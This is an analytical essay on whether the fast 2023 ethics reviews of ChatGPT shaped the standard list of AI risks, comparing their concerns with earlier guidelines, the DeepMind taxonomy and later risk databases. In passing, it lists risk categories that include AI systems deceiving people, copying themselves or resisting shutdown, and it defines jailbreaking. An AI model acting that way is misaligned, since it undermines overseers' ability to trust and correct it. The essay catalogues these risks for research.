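# The 2023 wave of ethics reviews of large language models and the standard list of risks

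## The reviews of 2023 and the claim about their influence

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the following year, scholars in medicine, education, management, information systems and ethics published many reviews of its likely benefits and harms. Many of these reviews list concerns under shared headings, such as bias, privacy and false information, and later surveys of AI ethics use some of the same headings. This overlap might suggest that the early reviews, because they came first and drew many readers, settled which risks later work treats as standard and pushed other concerns aside. Researchers have measured parts of this claim, but the rest is inference, and nobody appears to have tested the claim as a whole.

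A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. It answers a question by making that estimate over and over, adding a little text each time. *So what if ChatGPT wrote it?* (Dwivedi, Kshetri and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's GPT-3 as having 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and learning from web pages, books, research articles and online chatter. The first version of ChatGPT let people use a successor, GPT-3.5, through a chat window.

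Large language models existed before 2022. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, attributes their earlier obscurity to poor interfaces, weaker output and a lack of tuning for dialogue. ChatGPT removed those obstacles, and Lo (2023) reports in *What Is the Impact of ChatGPT on Education?* that it had 100 million active users by January 2023. A physician or a teacher with no programming skill could now type in an exam question and judge the reply. ChatGPT also produced the kind of text that academics grade and publish. It passed four law school exams at the University of Minnesota, and some schools banned it. Sallam (2023), in *ChatGPT Utility in Healthcare Education, Research, and Practice*, reported that a few papers listed it as an author, and editorials in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Lancet* condemned the practice. Scholars with no background in computer science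 therefore had a reason to write about language models and could try one themselves. *ChatGPT Research* (2025), a statistical study of publications, found 3,231 original articles on ChatGPT in 1,404 journals between January 2023 and late June 2024.

### Kinds of review, and what makes a risk canonical

A primary study reports its own data, for example the scores of ChatGPT on a medical exam. A review summarizes other papers, by methods that differ a good deal. In a systematic review, researchers search for and select studies by rules they state in advance. A rapid review simplifies or omits some of those steps to save time; Lo chose this method because a full systematic review can take months or years. A scoping review maps which topics a literature discusses without weighing the strength of the evidence. Hagendorff's scoping review covers 179 documents and sorts 378 issues into 19 topics,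 ranked by how often they come up. A high rank means that many authors raise a topic, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the topic is.

An umbrella review is a review of other reviews. *Impact of large language model (ChatGPT) in healthcare*, for instance, combines 17 systematic reviews and meta-analyses. Healthcare has many reviews to draw on. *Generative artificial intelligence in healthcare from the perspective of digital media* counts 27 systematic and 23 scoping reviews of ChatGPT's applications in the field.

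The term "fast review" covers any review of the ethics or risks of language models written and published within months of ChatGPT's release, including editorials and opinion papers that follow no formal search procedure.

A risk list, also called a taxonomy or framework, is a document that sorts the risks of AI into named categories. A general risk list covers AI across its uses, rather than only in one field such as nursing or schools. A risk is canonical if it appears in more than half of general risk lists and keeps appearing in later ones. Applying this definition requires collecting the lists, deciding when two differently worded categories are the same risk, and counting the lists that include each risk.

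The matching step can change which risks count as canonical. Hagendorff's top-ranked topic, fairness and bias, includes stereotyping and racism, but also the concentration of power in large AI laboratories, unequal access in poorer countries and the lack of diversity among AI researchers. Counting the whole topic as one risk makes all of these canonical, but some may fall far short if they are counted separately.

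### The reviews and their lists of concerns

Sallam's systematic review covered healthcare and academic writing. Sallam searched two databases up to mid-February 2023, found 280 records and kept 60, of which 58 raised at least one concern. Incorrect information came up in 20 records (33%), bias in 18 (30%), plagiarism in 14 (23%), and faulty references and lack of transparency in ten each. Fewer records mentioned legal problems, the model's 2021 knowledge cutoff, the spread of misinformation or copyright. The review lists privacy among the ethical concerns but does not count it separately. Ethical concerns as a group appear in 55% of the records, but no single concern reaches half, so the results again depend heavily on how broad each category is. Many of the records were letters and editorials, and a short letter that leaves out privacy is weak evidence that its author thought privacy unimportant.

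For education, Lo analyzed 50 articles from the first three months after the release. Lo drew the codes from the articles rather than an existing framework and identified five issues, which did not include privacy: biased training data, out-of-date knowledge, incorrect or fake information, plagiarism by students, and text that plagiarism detectors miss.

Dwivedi and colleagues gathered 43 short contributions from experts, many of them in management and information systems. They call it an editorial opinion paper and note that experts reviewed it informally, without the usual double-blind procedure. In the abstract, they list threats to privacy and security and the consequences of bias, misuse and misinformation. The contributors disagreed on whether governments should restrict ChatGPT or legislate on its use. *Generative AI and ChatGPT* (Nah, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a 28-page editorial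 also from information systems, covers applications, challenges and collaboration between people and AI. A more technical survey from April 2023, *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI*, groups the challenges under technical limitations, misuse, ethics and regulation.

Stahl and Eke (2023), two specialists in the ethics of technology, used the most elaborate procedure in *The ethics of ChatGPT*. They merged lists of issues from three established methods for judging new technologies, rather than starting from papers about ChatGPT. They then added a list that the European Parliament had published in 2020, which brought the total to 93 partly overlapping issues. For each issue, they briefly described how ChatGPT might affect it, for better and for worse. They scored the likelihood and severity of each effect from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two, for a maximum score of 9. Thirty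 issues reached that maximum for harm and 11 for benefit. Stahl and Eke say that the scores express their own interpretations. Their abstract puts eight concerns at the top: responsibility, inclusion, social cohesion, autonomy, safety, bias, accountability and environmental impact.

The table compares four of these papers, using only the concerns that each one names in its abstract or its main classification.

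| Concern | Sallam | Lo | Dwivedi and colleagues | Stahl and Eke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False or misleading content | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plagiarism | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Security | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Environmental harm | No | No | No | Yes |
| Social cohesion and inclusion | No | No | No | Yes |

Only bias appears in every column. Privacy, which many people would name first, appears in only two. The four papers agree less than one would expect if a single standard list had already existed in 2023. However, the reviewers may have been aware of a problem even where the table says "no". Stahl and Eke discuss disinformation and fabricated answers at some length, and one of the lists they merged has privacy as a category.

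Privacy's place on the list looks more secure in work from 2024. Hagendorff ranks fairness first, followed by safety, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and privacy. *Ethical ChatGPT* (2024) counts keywords in the abstracts of papers on the subject and finds that bias is the most frequent, followed by privacy and security, and transparency. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch (2024), in *The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare*, reviewed 53 records and found recurring concerns about fairness, bias, avoidance of harm, transparency and privacy, along with convincing but inaccurate content. These studies count different things in different literatures, so the comparison is rough.

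### The parts of the claim

The claim about influence joins five statements, and some of them could be true while others are false.

The easiest claim to support is that the reviews were fast, which anyone can check from publication dates. The next easiest is that they drew unusual attention. There is some direct evidence for this. *ChatGPT Research* found that the paper by Dwivedi and colleagues was the most cited article in its sample, with 564 citations against an average of 5.6. However, citation counts don't measure attention to a paper's list of risks, since some people may cite the paper only to support the fact that ChatGPT exists and that people argue about it.

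The claim also requires that later authors copied the lists. Moreno, Alvarez-Lozada and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Sallam, M. ChatGPT Utility in Healthcare Education, Research, and Practice*, expected Sallam's review to become "an important reference in future studies". Lo had already cited it by April 2023 and repeated several of its concerns in the introduction. But Lo excluded literature reviews from the analysis to avoid counting the same findings twice, so the five issues in education came from other papers. An author can therefore cite a review and still compile a list independently. Better evidence of copying would be a later list that has the same categories as an early review, including the same oddities and gaps, and cites no other source for them.

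Another claim is that the lists reached policy. One library record lists four citations in policy documents, and 506 in citation indexes, for the editorial by Nah and colleagues. The four citations establish that a fast review reached people who write policy, but only the text of the policy documents can show whether any official took a risk category from it.

The hardest claim to establish is that other risks lost attention as a result. Crowding out means that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. A risk's absence from a list is only weak evidence of this, since authors leave things out for many reasons. Stahl and Eke, for example, set aside the effects of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) as outside their scope, because their subject was ChatGPT's immediate capabilities. They added that these effects "may well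 turn out to be the most significant".

Stahl and Eke did complain about misplaced attention, but they blamed the debate over authorship and student essays for narrowing the discussion, not privacy and bias. If early prominence alone determined the later ranking, authorship and cheating should rank near the top. In Hagendorff's ranking, education comes eighth, behind six topics that have little to do with universities and one, hallucinations, that overlaps with their worries. Hagendorff's sample includes papers from 2021 onward and work on image generators, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, the result fits poorly with the simplest version of the claim.

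### Two rival explanations

The standard list may be older than the reviews. If so, writers in 2023 took categories that AI ethics had used for years and applied them to a new product. Stahl and Eke's paper is the clearest case, because it describes the borrowing step by step. The three methods that supplied most of its issues date from the early 2010s, and Stahl had helped to develop one of them. Stahl also contributed to the paper by Dwivedi and colleagues, so two of the best-known reviews of 2023 are not fully independent of each other.

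If inheritance is the main explanation, the categories of 2023 should match those in earlier lists, including some of the wording. Later authors should often cite the earlier lists directly, and fields without a prominent fast review should have much the same headings as fields with one. Inheritance is a weaker explanation for concerns specific to the new systems. Hagendorff notes that earlier studies had already found fairness, privacy, security, safety and transparency recurring in AI guidelines, but that hallucination, copyright and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) became topics only afterward.

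The other rival explanation is that these risks recur because they matter. Language models produce false statements and reproduce prejudice in their training data, and competent observers will keep noticing. If so, people who work separately, with different methods, should arrive at similar lists. Lo's result modestly supports this, since the coding began without a framework and still identified bias and false information. A risk's place on the lists should also follow evidence of harm, rising when incidents accumulate and falling when engineers fix the fault.

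Agreement between lists cannot show which of these accounts is right, because we would expect it under all of them. Stahl and Eke compared their issues with the 21 risks that researchers at the AI company DeepMind had listed in 2021, found considerable overlap, and counted this in favor of their analysis. The inference is sound if the two lists arose independently. If both drew on the same older discussions, the overlap reflects a common origin and is little evidence of whether either list is complete. Stahl and Eke also observe that the three methods they merged cite one another. They take this as a sign that the methods can be combined, but it also means that an entry found in all three lists was not identified independently three times.

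Both accounts can also be true. A risk may be serious, may have appeared on lists since 2010, and may still owe some of its prominence to a review that thousands of people read in 2023. A concern that has gone out of date would help to separate the two explanations. Sallam and Lo both recorded the complaint that ChatGPT lacked information about events after 2021, which was true of the version they studied. ChatGPT has since gained newer training data and the ability to search the web. If authors list risks because they matter, later papers should have dropped or revised that complaint. If later papers repeat it unchanged and cite a review from early 2023, copying is the more likely reason.

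## How quickly the reviews were published, and what they had to review

Journals usually print the dates when they received, accepted and published a paper, so readers can calculate its turnaround time, the number of days from submission to acceptance. Five papers from 2023 give some idea of the range. One is the editorial by Dwivedi and colleagues. Gill (2023) covers the technology behind ChatGPT, its applications and open research problems. Garg (2023) systematically reviews medical uses and raises concerns about originality, privacy, correctness, bias and legality. *Exploring the Ethical Dimensions of Using ChatGPT in Language Learning and Beyond* (Vaccino-Salvadore, 2023) is a commentary for a journal's special issue on ChatGPT and language learning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) published the fifth paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*.

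| Paper | Received | Accepted | Published online | Days to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwivedi and colleagues | March 1 | March 1 | March 11 | 0 |
| Gill | May 3 | By May 11 | May 11 | 8 or fewer |
| Garg | June 14 | July 6 | September 11 | 22 |
| Vaccino-Salvadore | May 30 | August 9 | August 14 | 71 |
| Wang and colleagues | April 7 | July 25 | August 11 | 109 |

The median for these five hand-picked papers is 22 days, but it rises to 46.5 days if just one of them, the editorial, is removed. The five can't represent all the reviews of 2023, and nobody appears to have measured turnaround across the whole group.

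The first row shows zero because the journal recorded the editorial as received and accepted on the same day, but the experts probably finished their informal review before then. The time since ChatGPT's release is a better guide to the pace of the work. In the 101 days after OpenAI launched the chatbot, Dwivedi and colleagues collected and edited 43 contributions and put their paper online.

The editors handling the paper by Wang and colleagues took 69 days to ask for a revision. The authors revised it in 20 days, and the journal took another 20 to accept the new version and 17 more to publish it. The journal that published Gill received a revised version six days after the original, so the referees' reading and the author's rewriting both had to fit into that time. A referee can read a paper properly in six days, but has little time left to check its sources or ask for new analysis.

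A paper that is accepted quickly isn't always published quickly. Garg's review was accepted after 22 days but published 67 days later. Vaccino-Salvadore's commentary took more than three times as long to be accepted, yet it was online 76 days after submission, 13 fewer than Garg's review.

Only some of the dates are available for two of the best-known reviews. Lo ran the final search for *What Is the Impact of ChatGPT on Education?* on February 28, 2023, and the article came out 49 days later, on April 18. That period included the remaining analysis and writing, peer review, revision and production, so the time from submission to publication was even shorter, unless Lo submitted an earlier draft and then repeated the search. Stahl and Eke's paper went online later, on September 9, 2023, more than nine months after ChatGPT's release and six months after the editorial by Dwivedi and colleagues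 in the same journal. The journal labeled it an opinion paper, despite its elaborate method.

### Ordinary publishing speeds

Whether 22 days is fast depends on the field. Petrou, a publishing analyst, compared turnaround times at 12 large publishers for *The Scholarly Kitchen*, a blog about academic publishing. Acceptance took about two months in biochemistry and about seven in economics. Times also varied considerably between journals in the same field. About 22% of biochemistry journals had a median above 120 days, and about 15% of economics journals had a median below 165 days.

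All five papers in the table were fast by the standards of economics. Compared with biochemistry papers, Vaccino-Salvadore's 71 days is close to normal and Wang and colleagues' 109 days is slow. Neither field is a perfect match, since the 2023 reviews came mostly from medicine, education and information systems. Petrou also counted only research and review articles, while two of the five papers are an editorial and a commentary, which contain no experiments for referees to check.

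Some of the speed had nothing to do with ChatGPT, because the open-access publisher MDPI had built its business on fast acceptance well before 2022. Petrou found that excluding MDPI's journals raises the wait in biochemistry from about two months to just under three. Older publishers then began to watch their own times more closely for fear of losing authors. Lo and Vaccino-Salvadore both published with MDPI, which might have handled articles on any other subject just as quickly.

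Speed varies even at MDPI. *ChatGPT Research*, the statistical study of publications, also appeared in one of its journals but took 203 days to be accepted. Slow review has a drawback too when a subject changes this fast. The article used data collected on June 24, 2024, and came out on February 18, 2025, so its counts were almost eight months old when it was published.

A short turnaround time isn't good evidence of a weak journal either. In Petrou's data, the top 5% of biochemistry journals by citations were about a month slower than the rest, but among the rest, rank made little difference to speed. A reader who had experience running journals objected that selective journals have more papers to sift. Petrou replied that the most selective ones are probably slow because they check papers more thoroughly. If so, papers that take a few weeks longer are sometimes checked better, but the dates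 alone aren't enough to tell which ones.

The dates also rarely show how many rounds of review a paper went through. Another reader pointed out that a journal could reject a paper and invite the author to resubmit it as new, which would reset the submission date. Some publishers count from the day the revised version arrives. Petrou thinks this is uncommon, and left one group of journals out of the published results because of it. Very short times, such as the eight days for Gill's paper, are therefore more reliable as a sign that a journal moved fast than as an exact measure of its review time.

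### The growth of the literature

The literature on ChatGPT was small in early 2023 and growing very quickly. *ChatGPT Research* cites earlier counts from Web of Science, a large index of journals. One group found 333 publications up to June 2023, and another found 1,239 up to January 2024. The study's own search found 3,231 by late June 2024. The three searches used somewhat different rules, so the rate of growth is approximate, but a review that closed its search in February 2023 missed nearly all of this work.

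*One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI*, from April 2023, already reported at least 500 articles with ChatGPT in the title or abstract. That is well above the Web of Science figure for June, probably because many of the articles were preprints, which authors post online before peer review.

The 3,231 articles were also spread thinly, averaging about 2.3 per journal. The *Cureus Journal of Medical Science* published the most, with 189, followed by *JMIR Medical Education* with 50 and *IEEE Access* with 43. Many editors must have been handling their first or second paper on the subject. They had few specialists to ask for a review and, in the first months, hardly any earlier findings to compare a paper with.

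These totals also overstate the amount of evidence. The study describes its sample as "original articles", but the sample includes the editorial by Dwivedi and colleagues, which contains no experiment. Counts from medicine give a rough idea of how many papers reported data. One earlier count cited in *ChatGPT Research* found 724 articles on ChatGPT in the medical database PubMed up to July 1, 2023. Another, which searched four databases for January to July, examined 267 primary studies. If the two searches are comparable, a little over a third of the medical papers had data of their own. The searches may not be comparable, because each team decided for itself what to include.

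### What an early review could draw on

Lo's article shows most clearly what material was available in the first three months. Lo first searched seven academic databases, which returned only 50 results in total, so Lo added a title search on Google Scholar. That search returned 367 more, many of them news stories and social media posts. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, Lo read 55 articles in full and kept 50.

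Thirty-two of those 50 (64%) were preprints, 16 (32%) had appeared in journals, and the other two were an e-book and a report. Most of the evidence in this peer-reviewed article had therefore not been peer reviewed. Nineteen of the 50 came from researchers in the United States, and no other country accounted for more than four.

Two of the articles that Lo read in full and then excluded were literature reviews. In the introduction, Lo describes two existing reviews, one by Sallam that covered 60 records and one by Mhlanga on education that analyzed eight articles. Scholars were therefore already reviewing the literature by the end of February 2023, when very little of it had been published.

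Other early reviews in medicine were small too. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026) collected 42 systematic reviews, rated most of them very poor in quality, and listed how many studies each one included. The seven dated 2023 included 6, 6, 20, 22, 60, 102 and 118 studies, for a median of 22. The review with 102 is about language software in psychiatry generally, so it could use research from before ChatGPT. The review with 60 is Sallam's, and it includes many letters and editorials. Yarar and colleagues treat the items in all these reviews as primary studies, but a letter to a journal isn't one, so some of the reviews had less data behind them than a reader would expect from these counts.

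Reviews did not become much larger even though the literature grew several times over. In the same list, the 26 reviews from 2024 that reported a number have a median of 33 studies. Haste therefore explains only part of why the reviews were so small. Many authors also chose narrow subjects, such as ChatGPT in intensive care nursing, where the reviewers found five studies.

### How thin evidence shapes a list of concerns

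Within three months of the release, researchers could test ChatGPT only by giving it exams, checking whether its references were real, or running its essays through plagiarism software. In Lo's sample, 21 of the 50 articles evaluated the chatbot with tests, exams or interviews, and all but one of those concerned higher education. Medical education had the most results, from the United States, China, Korea, India, Singapore and elsewhere. ChatGPT reached a passing score on the American medical licensing exam in some tests, failed the American Heart Association's exams, and scored below the average student on the Chinese licensing exam.

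Some of the concerns on Lo's list rest on tests of this kind. In one study Lo describes, Khalil and Er had ChatGPT write 50 essays and checked 25 with each of two plagiarism detectors. The average similarity to existing text was 13.72% with one program and 8.76% with the other, low enough for the essays to pass as original. Several other papers found invented references. Lo's findings include no comparable measurement for biased training data, which is also on the list, and the five headings don't show which concerns had been measured.

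Other harms take longer to observe. Nobody could know by February 2023 whether students who used ChatGPT for a year learned less, or whether hospitals that adopted it made more mistakes. To include such concerns, a reviewer had to rely on predictions or on experience with older technology. A reviewer who kept only concerns raised in the collected papers could list a slow harm only if somebody had already written an opinion piece about it.

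Counting records makes this harder to see. Sallam's count of 18 records that raised bias would be the same whether all 18 were careful experiments or short letters from worried physicians. The writers also weren't fully independent of each other. They were commenting in the same few weeks, often after reading the same news reports and journal editorials. Many were teachers, physicians or editors who had to decide what to do about essays and manuscripts, so plagiarism and false references were likely to rank high. This is an inference from who was writing and when, since no one seems to have traced individual letters to what their writers had read.

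Opinion pieces can also broaden a list, because an author who needs no data can raise any subject, including ones that are hard to study. Stahl and Eke, who didn't start from studies of ChatGPT, listed 93 issues, while Lo listed five. Thin evidence is a bigger problem for ranking concerns than for listing them. Without measurements, a reviewer can rank them only by how often people mention them or by personal judgment, as Stahl and Eke openly did.

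### The case for publishing quickly

Lo defended publishing quickly on the grounds that schools were already making decisions about ChatGPT and most of what teachers knew about its abilities came from the press. A full systematic review would have arrived after many of those decisions. That spring, *What Is the Impact of ChatGPT on Education?* gave teachers a summary of how well the chatbot performed in different subjects, advice on setting assignments, and a warning that ordinary plagiarism software would miss its text.

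Lo also kept much of the usual procedure. The article follows PRISMA, a widely used standard for reporting how reviewers search for and select studies, and states its search terms, dates and reasons for exclusion. Someone who distrusts the result can repeat the search or extend it past February. A reader can do much less with an editorial that gives no method for choosing its issues. The coding was weaker because Lo sorted the articles into categories alone, with no one to check them. But slower reviews often have a similar weakness. Yarar and colleagues report that only two of the reviews they collected formally measured agreement between reviewers.

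All 50 articles dealt with the original version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, by the time Lo's review came out, so the exam scores were already partly out of date. Lo seems to have expected this. The review reports that software made to recognize AI writing was "(still) able" to detect ChatGPT's essays, and the bracketed word suggests that the result might not last. Concerns about plagiarism and false references dated more slowly because they depended less on the version.

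Rapid publication does less harm if later authors replace weak early evidence with better evidence, and there are signs that this happened in education. *From hype to insight* (2024), a study of citations and online mentions, concludes that research on ChatGPT in education was moving "from rapid publication to rigorous research". That describes the new papers, but the old ones can still be found in searches. When Yarar and colleagues updated their search in February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, 35 of the 42 reviews in their final list dated from 2023 or 2024.

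## Which risks were listed before ChatGPT

Most of the risk categories in the 2023 reviews appear in documents from before November 2022, as we would expect if the reviews inherited them. By 2019, privacy, bias and misuse were established topics in companies' and governments' guidelines for AI in general. False answers were added to the list in 2021, when researchers began to write at length about language models. Only a few concerns, such as cheating by students, were new in 2023.

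### Ethics guidelines up to 2020

In the second half of the 2010s, companies, government agencies, professional societies and campaign groups published principles for the ethical use of AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 of these guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. They sorted the contents into 11 principles and counted how many guidelines mention each one. Transparency appears in 73 guidelines, fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appear in fewer than half of the guidelines, and the least common are sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

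The principles don't correspond one-to-one with risks. An organization that asks for fairness is presumably worried about discrimination, but transparency is mostly a means of preventing other harms. Misuse, which in some guidelines includes cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, comes under avoidance of harm instead of having its own heading among the 11. The most common harms under avoidance of harm are discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily harm, so bias and privacy each appear twice in the scheme. Jobin and colleagues also note that fears about jobs, misuse, accountability and bias were already prominent in scientific papers and the press.

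Other surveys of the guidelines found much the same. A 2020 evaluation by Hagendorff, who later wrote the scoping review of generative AI, found accountability, privacy and fairness in 80% of guidelines, according to *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021). Hagendorff's later review compares this evaluation with the study by Jobin and colleagues and with *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 survey by Fjeld and colleagues. In all three, accountability and beneficence (doing good) recurred alongside fairness, privacy and safety. The surveys probably covered many of the same guidelines, so their results aren't independent.

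The guidelines had more terms in common than policies. Many did not define privacy, and few defined responsibility. Some recommended that developers collect larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while others recommended giving people more control over their data, which makes such collection harder. The guidelines also came from a small part of the world. The United States produced 20 of the 84 and the United Kingdom 14, and Jobin and colleagues found none from an individual African or South American country.

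### The first papers on language models

These guidelines contained little about programs that write. Then, in 2021, several groups of researchers published long papers on the risks of language models.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, pointed out that a model trained on ordinary text also learns the assumptions in it. The phrase "women doctors", for instance, suggests that a doctor is normally a man. The paper warned that a model can preserve the values of the period when its training text was written, and so may hinder movements that try to change how people speak. It also discussed the environmental harm from training and the uneven distribution of benefits between social groups.

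Bommasani and colleagues discussed more risks in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 212-page report on large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Hagendorff cites it on the concentration of power in large laboratories, harmful content, job losses, environmental damage and copyright. Scholars were therefore discussing copyright in connection with these models at least a year before most people had used one.

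### The DeepMind list

The most detailed list came from 23 researchers, most of them at DeepMind. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas. The researchers began the work in autumn 2020, finished it in summer 2021 and released it that December, almost a year before ChatGPT. They gathered risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, and from civil society groups and news reports, and added some from their own experience.

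| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude some people; toxic language; worse performance for some groups |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, as in medicine or law; advice that leads users to unethical or illegal acts |
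| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance on systems that seem human; exploiting users' trust to obtain private information; stereotypes in a system's apparent gender or ethnicity |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental costs of operation; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access to the benefits |

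The first area has the most evidence. In one test that Weidinger and colleagues cite, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5%. To illustrate exclusion, they imagine a model that defines a family as a married man and woman with children. Their example of unequal performance is a model that can explain in English whether dolphins are fish but cannot usefully answer the same question in Czech. They attribute these problems to models learning to imitate their training text. A model that does this well will also reproduce the prejudice in that text.

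An information hazard is harm that comes from true information. ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Other researchers had estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples they drew from GPT-2 were copied word for word from the training text. A model might also infer something private that its training data never stated, such as a politician's personal habits from posts on social media. Weidinger and colleagues labeled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", and they classed leaks as observed and inference as anticipated.

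The third area covers what most people now call hallucination. A model may produce a false sentence because people often write something similar. The listed risks include users following wrong medical or legal advice and people coming to distrust shared information in general. The fourth area covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to write personalized scams or computer viruses.

The fifth area covers programs that hold conversations, and it describes ChatGPT well though it was written a year before the release. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as almost human may overestimate its abilities or confide in it too readily. A company that makes its assistant "female" may reinforce the idea that assistants are women. The last area covers the effects of widespread use, including electricity consumption, the loss of good jobs and the exclusion of people who lack the hardware or skills to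 benefit.

Weidinger and colleagues left out of their list the working conditions of people who label training data, the supply chains for computer hardware, and models that combine text with images. They also excluded superintelligence and anything else that depended on abilities several years away. They called the list "merely a starting point". In 2022 the team presented a revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, at a conference on fairness and accountability. It kept the six areas but renamed some, changing "toxicity" to "hate speech", for example.

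### Old and new concerns in the reviews of 2023

The next table compares these older sources with three of the 2023 reviews. The entries for Lo come from the five issues in that article, those for Dwivedi and colleagues from their abstract, and those for Nah and colleagues from the AI Risk Repository, a database discussed below.

| Concern | Guidelines in Jobin and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues | Lo | Dwivedi and colleagues | Nah and colleagues | Status in 2023 |
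|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Old |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Old |
| Deliberate misuse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Old |
| Job losses | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Old |
| Lack of transparency | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Old |
| Environmental harm | In a few | Yes | No | No | No | Old |
| Too much trust in chatbots | Rarely | Yes | No | No | No | Mostly from 2021 |
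| False answers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 2021 |
| Copyright | No | In passing | No | No | Yes | Partly new |
| Cheating and plagiarism | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | New |

Eight of the ten concerns were on a list published before ChatGPT. Weidinger and colleagues had touched on a ninth, copyright, when they noted that models can memorize protected text. The entries for the 2023 reviews again cover only headline items, so they omit some risks the reviews discuss, such as job losses in Dwivedi and colleagues.

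Cheating is the clear exception, because students could not use a language model for homework in large numbers until one was free and easy to use. The 2023 reviews had their best chance of setting the agenda on this concern, since no older list covered it.

The table supports the idea that the 2023 reviews inherited their risks from earlier lists, but it can't show why a particular author included a particular risk. The writers whose articles Lo analyzed, for instance, may have worried about bias because of older work on AI or because they saw biased answers themselves.

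### What changed by 2024

Hagendorff's review can show how the subject changed after ChatGPT, because its search covers papers from 2021 onward. Hagendorff searched Google Scholar, PhilPapers and arXiv with 29 keywords, and ran five more searches on Elicit, an AI tool for finding papers. The review considered only the first 25 results of each search, or the first 50 on Elicit. This produced 1,674 results, 1,120 after duplicates were removed, and 162 of those met the criteria. The other 17 of the 179 documents came from reference lists and later monitoring.

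Fairness ranked first, well ahead of safety. The next topics after the top five were chatbot interaction risks, security, education and alignment, which means making an AI system's behavior match human values. Cybercrime, regulation and jobs followed. Transparency, the most common principle in the 2019 guidelines, ranked thirteenth.

The high rank of safety counts against the claim that the fast reviews set the list. Hagendorff's safety category covers AI that equals or exceeds human abilities, systems that deceive people, copy themselves or resist being shut down, and the use of AI to make weapons. None of the three reviews in the table has these among its main concerns, and Stahl and Eke deliberately exclude the effects of artificial general intelligence. Safety must have reached second place mainly through other papers.

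Hagendorff counts these topics as new since the older guidelines: jailbreaking, hallucination, copyright, alignment, harmful content and leaks of private data. Trustworthiness and accountability had become less prominent, fairness and safety more prominent, and the discussion of transparency and sustainability had changed little.

"New" here means absent from the guidelines. DeepMind's 2021 list already included harmful content, leaks and, under another name, hallucination. Jailbreaking is more plausibly new, since none of the list's 21 risks describes it.

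The decline in mentions of accountability may also have less to do with ChatGPT than with the kind of document. A company writing a code of conduct has to say who is responsible for what, while a scholar cataloging a technology's harms has less reason to and may treat accountability as part of the remedy.

Citations also fit the idea that later reviews took their risks from the older lists. Hagendorff cites the 2022 version of the DeepMind list under nine of the 19 topics, including four of the top five. But Hagendorff also cites Ray's quickly written 2023 review of ChatGPT under nine topics, including all of the top five, and Dwivedi and colleagues under six. An author who cites both an old list and a new review for the same risk may have learned of it from either, or from neither.

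### A comparison of 72 risk lists

The best data for a comparison over time come from the AI Risk Repository, a database kept by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. In *The AI Risk Repository* (*Patterns*, 2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues report that the database contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They found 43 of the documents through a search in April 2024 and follow-up work, including advice from experts, and added 31 from recommendations up to December 2025. They included only documents that propose a classification of AI risks across several sectors and places.

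They then sorted the risks in two ways. One scheme classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether this is done on purpose, and whether it happens before or after release. The other groups risks by the kind of harm, into seven domains and 24 narrower categories.

Slattery and colleagues based their scheme for harms, published in 2026, on the 2022 version of the DeepMind list, which was finished before ChatGPT existed. They chose that list because it was comprehensive and widely cited. They tried to fit the risks from other documents into it and changed it where they couldn't. The risks that most often didn't fit were failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and problems of competition and regulation. Six of the seven final domains still correspond to the six areas from 2021, and the seventh covers safety and technical failure.

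The supplement shows which of the 24 categories each document covers. Two of the 74 documents contain no risks that fit these categories. The table groups the other 72 by year and shows how many include each of five risks. Misuse combines three categories: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud.

| Risk | Before 2023 (16 lists) | 2023 (25 lists) | 2024–2025 (31 lists) |
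|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 10 (63%) | 14 (56%) | 21 (68%) |
| Loss of privacy | 8 (50%) | 12 (48%) | 21 (68%) |
| Misuse | 12 (75%) | 14 (56%) | 26 (84%) |
| False or misleading information | 2 (13%) | 10 (40%) | 15 (48%) |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 11 (69%) | 10 (40%) | 14 (45%) |

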